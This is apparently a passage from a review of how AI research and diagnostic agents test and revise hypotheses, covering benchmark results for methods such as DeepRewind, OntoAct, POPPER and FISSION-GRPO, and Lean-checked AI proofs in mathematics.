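They tested the parts separately against Open Deep Research, the unmodified agent. The table gives results for GPT-4o on DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks. Recall is the share of the reference findings that the agent's report contained.

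| Version | Recall | Accepted conclusions that later evidence invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Graph only | 16.3% | 31.5% |
| Graph and predictions, with no action taken | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Rollback without blocking | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking without rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Blocking and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Recording the dependencies added only 0.1 points of recall. Nearly all the gain came from acting on the record, and most of it from blocking conclusions rather than undoing them. Precision (the share of reported findings that matched the reference) also rose from 55.8% to 58.7%, so the agent didn't gain recall just by writing more.

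The drop in invalidated conclusions is weaker evidence, because an agent can also lower that number by accepting fewer conclusions or by failing to find counter-evidence. The measure also uses the same thresholds as DeepRewind's own monitor.

In another experiment, GPT-4o started from the least plausible of five competing answers. Recall fell by 3.3 points (to 12.9%) for the unmodified agent and by about half as much, 1.7 points (to 17.9%), with DeepRewind.

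### Asking questions that separate rival causes

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) addresses cases where one plausible cause draws attention away from the others. Its agent interviews a user about a technical fault. One part of the program conducts the interview and proposes a diagnosis, another keeps a weighted list of possible causes, and a third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause. If the proposed diagnosis differs from the leading cause on the list, the agent asks a question that should distinguish between them. If they agree, it looks for a rival cause that it hasn't yet challenged.

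Suppose a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the suspected causes are a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor. The agent can ask whether the motor hums when the pump fails to start. A hum suggests power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch. It doesn't prove the capacitor is at fault, because a mechanical blockage could also make the motor hum without turning.

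Marozzo and Liò took 100 solved cases from technical forums. A simulated user answered questions without seeing the solution, and an automatic evaluator scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, with partial credit for finding the right part of the system. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the investigator scored 79.2. The best alternative, which also reasoned and asked questions, scored 72.8, and a direct answer scored 67.3. The 95% confidence intervals of the top two overlap, though comparing their scores case by case would be more precise.

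The agent asked 5.2 questions on average, compared with 3.7 for the best alternative. More questions alone probably don't explain the gain, because a simpler method that asked five scored only 72.3. Removing the part that challenges the leading cause lowered the investigator's score to 74.0, while removing the updates to the weights lowered it only to 78.5. On these cases, choosing better questions mattered much more than keeping numerical beliefs up to date.

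A long list of causes didn't guarantee a good diagnosis either. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, recorded 21 causes per case. It would have scored 84.0 if it had always chosen the best cause on its list, but it scored 61.5, below the direct answer. The investigator recorded nine causes and could have scored 89.2. It fell 10 points short, and some of that gap may be unavoidable because the user can't always supply the observation needed to identify the cause.

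Marozzo and Liò tested the effect of a misleading user by adding a plausible but wrong guess to ten of the cases. The investigator's average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0, and it chose the suggested cause twice. The drop is small, but they didn't test another method on the same ten cases, so the result can't show that the investigator resists such guesses better than a plain agent would.

### Rules for refuting a cause

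*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to refute a cause to a program rather than to the model. Before a task, the model reads maintenance records and turns them into general rules, each with the readings it requires. During the task, it proposes causes and repairs, and the program checks them:

- A cause is *open* while any required reading is missing.
- It is *confirmed* when every required reading agrees with it.
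- It is *refuted* when one reading contradicts it, or when the agent carries out the repair and the fault remains.

For example, suppose a machine has stopped and the agent suspects that the storage unit feeding it has run out. The program confirms this cause only if the storage is empty and no new material is arriving, and it then allows a refill. If material is arriving, the program refutes the cause. If the storage is empty but the agent hasn't inspected the supply, the program leaves the cause undecided. A refill command that the system rejects doesn't count as evidence, because the repair never happened.

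Lee and colleagues tested this on simulated factories, each with one hidden fault. The strongest alternative, IfR, takes lessons from the same records and stores them as ordinary sentences. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning.

| Factory size | Repaired by OntoAct | Repaired by IfR | Failed repairs per task, OntoAct | Failed repairs per task, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
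| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

OntoAct's advantage over IfR was in tasks where the agent had to piece together a chain of dependencies from separate records. It repaired 31 of 44 factories in those tasks, while IfR repaired 13. In tasks designed to require ruling out wrong causes, OntoAct repaired 25 of 28 factories and IfR repaired 26, so doing this better doesn't seem to be the main reason for OntoAct's higher success rate.

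Refutation did prevent wasted repairs. In the medium factories, the program notified the model 139 times that the evidence had refuted the cause behind a proposed repair. In 137 of these cases the repair targeted the wrong part, and the agent held back or changed all 137. But these cases involved only 31 different repairs, so the model often proposed a repair again after the program had stopped it.

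The strict rule also removed some correct causes. Across all the factories, the program discarded 511 of the 522 tracked hypotheses that named the wrong part, but kept only 63 of the 82 that named the right one. Some of those 19 losses may be harmless, because a hypothesis can name the right part but predict the wrong readings, and another hypothesis naming the same part may survive. The rule would be riskier in a real factory, where a faulty sensor could lead the program to discard the true cause, and where repairing one of two faults might not restart production.

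### Limiting false acceptances

An agent that keeps testing until something looks significant will eventually accept a false hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a method that limits how often this happens. For example, to test the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal, one agent proposes a measurable consequence and a statistical test. This agent sees descriptions of the available datasets but not the data. A model checks whether the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.

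The program converts each p-value $p_i$ into a number called an e-value and multiplies the results:

$$e_i=\kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1},\qquad E=e_1e_2\cdots e_n$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If there is no effect and p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average e-value is exactly 1. As long as each test remains valid given the earlier ones, the average product is also at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. The program can therefore accept the hypothesis as soon as $E$ reaches 10 and keep the false-acceptance rate at or below 10%.

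In the ZAP70 example, the numbers correspond to $\kappa=1/2$. The first test gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave 0.00047 and brought the reported product to 30.8, so the program accepted the hypothesis. (This total fits the formula only if the failed third test also counted as 0.5.)

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that there is no relationship, rather than the agent's own hypothesis. A test that finds nothing lowers the product of the tests' e-values, but the only possible verdicts are "validated" and "not validated". The method guards against accepting a hypothesis too easily but gives the agent no rule for dropping one.

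With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8.2% of false hypotheses about interleukin-2 and 58.0% of true ones, while Self-Refine accepted 10.0% of the false ones and 18.3% of the true ones. On DiscoveryBench, which covers several fields, POPPER accepted 10.3% of false hypotheses and 63.8% of true ones, compared with 7.8% and 38.3% for ReAct. Nine human specialists performed about as well as POPPER on the interleukin-2 task but took nearly ten times as long.

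The 10% limit holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid, and both depend on the model. Without the relevance check, false acceptances on the interleukin-2 task rose to 34.0%. Huang and colleagues created the false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which tends to remove misleading correlations along with real ones. In real data, two genes can be active together although neither regulates the other, so a false claim that one regulates the other could pass a test with a valid p-value.

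### Training on failed tool calls

Some small models respond to a tool error by making the same invalid call again. Ordinary reinforcement learning may not correct this. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a task, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

$$\hat A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all attempts fail with the same reward, every $\hat A_j$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

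Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, add an error message to each of a model's failed attempts to use a tool, have the model make several new attempts from that point, and train it on the results. A separate model, which is given the correct call, writes the messages for calls with the right format but the wrong content. Human reviewers judged that 96% of a sample of these messages didn't give away the answer.

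On BFCL v4 Multi-Turn, a test of multi-step tool use, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 46.75%, compared with 42.75% for ordinary GRPO. The share of runs that succeeded after an error rose by 5.7 points, while the share that succeeded without an error rose by 1.75 points, so better recovery accounts for much of the gain. When every failure received the same general warning instead of a specific message, accuracy reached only 44.0%.

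In one file-handling task, the model trained with ordinary GRPO responded to an invalid path by using a command option that didn't exist. After the new training, it searched for the file before retrying. This is useful replanning, but it doesn't show that the model would drop a wrong hypothesis, because a wrong hypothesis often produces no error message.

### Stronger models and equal budgets

Four of the methods can be compared across models by accuracy. In the comparison column, the baseline is the unmodified agent for DeepRewind, the best alternative questioning method for the investigator, IfR for OntoAct, and ordinary GRPO for Fission-GRPO.

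| Method and measure | Model | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRewind, recall on DRBench | GPT-4o | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | 40.3% |
| Investigator, diagnostic score | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.8 | 79.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.4 | 76.1 |
| OntoAct, repairs in medium factories | GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning | 86.1% | 97.2% |
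| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 66.7% | 100% |
| Fission-GRPO, BFCL accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 46.8% |

The gains from DeepRewind are about the same for GPT-5.4 as for the much weaker GPT-4o. OntoAct's lead over IfR narrowed when Luna used extended reasoning, partly because OntoAct had almost reached 100%. Even with extended reasoning, IfR made 9.8 failed repairs per task, against 0.8 for OntoAct. Fission-GRPO's results cover only small models, and it may help larger ones less. Without this training, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from more than half of its errors, while Qwen3-8B recovered from about a fifth.

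Extra computing explains little of OntoAct's advantage. In the medium factories, OntoAct used about 266,000 tokens per task, against 422,000 for IfR, and reading the records beforehand added only about 59,000 tokens per factory. DeepRewind used 6.5% more input tokens and took 14% longer than the unmodified agent. These are modest increases, but Abaskohi and colleagues didn't give the unmodified agent a matching amount of extra searching.

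Zhang and colleagues compared Fission-GRPO with ordinary GRPO at equal numbers of training updates. Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and ordinary GRPO 41.75% after 432 updates each, and 46.12% and 43.75% after 312. These update counts don't include the computation used by the model that writes the error messages. The comparison for the investigator is less controlled, because its methods shared a limit on questions but not on model calls, and the investigator makes several calls for each answer it receives. A simpler method that did as much reasoning might close part of the gap.

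Weaker models can follow a procedure without getting its benefits. Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them. GPT-4.1 proposed four, and in one of its three runs it ran computations but never attached the results to a hypothesis. With POPPER, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2, despite the method's nominal limit of 10%. OpenAI's o1 accepted 3.1% of them, but it accepted fewer of the true ones than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (33.6% against 58.0%).

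## Results from complete systems in mathematics, medicine, research and office work

Companies now run these loops with stronger models and far more computing power than most of the experiments used. A reader can learn about the loop from their results only by knowing what proposes an answer, what checks it and what happens when a check fails. Mathematics has the most reliable checker, Lean, which is a programming language and proof checker.

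### How Lean rejects an invalid step

Mathematicians write a proof in Lean as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted. Suppose a mathematician writes that $x-(y-z)$ equals $x-y-z$ and cites the library's rule for subtracting a difference. The rule gives $x-y+z$, so the kernel rejects the step. It also rejects a step that applies a theorem without proving the theorem's conditions. To cancel $a$ from $ab=ac$, for example, the proof has to show that $a$ isn't zero.

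When Lean rejects a proof, the agent learns exactly where the proof failed. But the rejection doesn't show that the claim is false, because Lean also rejects faulty proofs of true claims. The agent has to decide whether to repair the proof or give up the claim.

The kernel can itself contain bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and that Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy supervision, along with a proof that its checking method is consistent if set theory is. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. A proof that passes both kernels is therefore much safer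 than one that passes the same kernel twice, since a second verifier adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement expresses the question they meant to ask. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Its Lean code states that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and every $n\geq3$. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

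Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the code covered only values of $n$ divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof that has been known for centuries, and a careless reader might think it proved the full theorem.

Some statements are also hard to read. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state it take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the 26 exceptional groups on the list are defined correctly.

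### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, says that the zeros of the zeta function that determine the distribution of prime numbers all lie on one vertical line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

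The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels accepted the result.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files. Lean lets an author mark a step as unproved and continue, but this adds an axiom to everything that depends on that step. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it too.

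Much less is public about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. In the statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The Lean files contain only the finished argument, so they don't show whether Claude dropped any ideas along the way because Lean rejected a step.

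Anthropic gave more detail about an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove it. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (other Claude agents that each did part of the work). The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments.

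This attempt didn't prove the hypothesis either, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The subagents then looked for counterexamples to the new result and proved it again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the argument, and Claude and another employee wrote a version that Lean accepted.

A single known zero can refute a proposed formula within seconds, so the numerical checks could rule out bad ideas before anyone wrote a formal proof. Lean was still needed to check the proofs, because even thousands of zeros that fit a formula don't prove it. Anthropic's summary gives totals but doesn't show which failed checks led to which new ideas. Researchers could trace this in the detailed transcripts the company also published.

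Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Without them, the search might have ended after the first 650 ideas. These instructions to continue contained no mathematical evidence, so they changed Claude's plan without correcting any hypothesis.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous open question was whether speeds in a flow that starts smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents found the proof in early September.

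The official problem has four versions. Proving either of the first two would show that flows stay smooth, and proving either of the others would show that they can break down. OpenAI assigned the two kinds to separate groups of agents rather than leaving the agents to decide which answer was right. A group that began with the wrong expectation could have kept it to the end without stopping another group from finding the answer. This protects the whole system against premature commitment, but it doesn't require any agent to revise a belief.

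The agents also worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and proved that those flows can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from other problems, included the Euler solution in the agents' prompts, and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a newer version of the model when one became available. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

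GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and have it checked. OpenAI doesn't report whether Lean exposed any gaps in the proof or who repaired them, and it doesn't describe the approaches that failed earlier. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, so a record of their corrections may exist, but the public account gives only the number of messages.

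Lean verifies only the exact statement being proved. This result settles the prize problem, whose official wording allows an outside force, but it doesn't show whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, made verification in Lean a condition for publishing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that they released three results that Lean had verified and held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished.

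### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned in the release notes, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on the same construction. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, as it rejects the one with $x$, $y$ and $z$.

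The withdrawals are still weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three came from one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error in a random manuscript would more likely than not have been in one of those. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust a Lean proof.

The Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim, either. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

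Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier. They note that OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the model reached the answer directly or first abandoned a wrong idea. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI released nothing it produced for about nine in ten of them. Records of those failures would help show how often the model recognised that an approach wasn't working.

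### Diagnosis and the choice of experiments

No program can verify a diagnosis the way Lean verifies a proof. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues tested it on simulated cases based on published reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 80% of them correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting, while generalist physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were not allowed outside resources, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in practice.

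In MAI-DxO, a language model plays five roles. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another picks tests to distinguish between them. A third acts as devil's advocate, pointing out findings that contradict the leading diagnosis and proposing tests that could refute it.

This role addresses the anchoring that other studies found in clinical agents, but these percentages don't measure how much it contributes. A system that usually starts with the right diagnosis could reach 80% without ever revising it. To measure the role's effect, researchers would have to run the same model with and without it on cases where the first diagnosis was wrong. Testing is also easier in the simulation than in a hospital, where a test can harm a patient or its result can come too late.

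In research that runs on computers, one way to judge how well a model chooses experiments is to count the computing it needs to reach a result, but this doesn't measure how well it revises its beliefs. Suppose one model guesses the right explanation at once and uses ten hours of computing to confirm it, while another starts with a wrong explanation, refutes it in two hours and confirms the right one in eight. The two would look equally efficient, although only the second corrected itself. A lower total could also come from either better first ideas or dropping poor ones sooner. To measure revision, researchers could give every model the same wrong explanation to start with and record how much computing each model uses before dropping it.

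### A vendor's test of its own spreadsheet agent

Among these cases, only Dastidar's figures for a commercial system separate the checking step from everything else. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which sells the agent, and nobody outside the company has replicated the figures.

The spreadsheet test used 400 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook with software that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model doesn't get their results. LibreOffice then recalculates the workbook, and a specially trained model of about 4 billion parameters compares the resulting values with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Opus makes a targeted fix and the workbook goes through the check again, for at most two rounds.

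The whole system scored 91.25%, 11 points more than the 80.25% listed for Opus alone on the public leaderboard. The recalculation loop ran on 397 of the tasks and accounted for 1.5 points of the gain, or six tasks. Better prompts and the rest of the scaffold accounted for the other 9.5 points, but this figure is less certain because the leaderboard score comes from a separate run with a three-line prompt.

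| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The catch rate is therefore 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the fix rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be from about 10% to 35%, and the true fix rate from about 41% to 93%. Even so, detection is clearly the weak point, because catching the 32 missed errors could add up to eight points to the score, while repairing every flagged error would add only half a point. Recalculation gave the verifier the values it needed, but the verifier still had to detect that some were wrong.

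Dastidar reports that 26 tasks went into a second round after the agent changed its work in the first, and that 22 of them passed. In the table, the verifier flagged only eight tasks, and Dastidar doesn't explain what prompted the other changes. If the verifier prompted them, the table omits some of its catches or false alarms, and the rates would change. Dastidar also hasn't yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause.

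The loop rescued six tasks with the small verifier but only two when the large model that had written the workbooks was the verifier, though each version ran only once. The test also did not include a large verifier from another company. If such a model also rescued only two tasks, the small verifier's advantage would probably come from its training, while six rescues would make its independence the more likely reason.

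Leni also tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require long chains of tool use. In this test, a planning model checks each intermediate result and can change the remaining steps. It changed them on about 38% of the tasks, mostly because a source had failed. An agent that looks for another website after a page fails to load is replanning, but it may not be correcting a wrong belief. Dastidar estimates that checking added about one point to the GAIA score, but warns that there isn't yet enough data to isolate its effect.

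### Success without belief revision

A complete system can succeed even if none of its agents ever learns from a failed check. Suppose each attempt at a proof starts afresh and has a chance $p$ of being right, and a perfect checker discards the wrong ones. After $N$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of one in a thousand of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and more than 99% in 5,000. Large searches with Lean could in principle succeed this way, though the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem clearly built on one another's results.

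This strategy depends on a nearly perfect checker. If a checker accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones, then with the same $p$ only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Diagnosis and office work rarely have a checker as strict as Lean, so more attempts help less there unless the model also makes better guesses or learns from its failures.

The number of attempts can affect the score more than the checking step does, even in ordinary benchmarks. Leni's agent scored 75.2% on GAIA with one attempt per question, and 83.0% when a question counted as solved if any of the stored runs had solved it. That gain of almost eight points is several times Dastidar's estimate of the gain from checking, but it requires already knowing which run was right. An earlier company report gave 77.6% because it counted the best of several runs for some questions.

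The mathematics cases also differ in human guidance and model strength. Alpöge steered Claude for months with expert knowledge, Sumner mostly encouraged it, and most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. In the Navier–Stokes search, the researchers moved agents between problems, shared insights between groups and upgraded the model within the same few days. A fair test of the loop would keep these factors fixed and change only whether the agents see the results of their checks.
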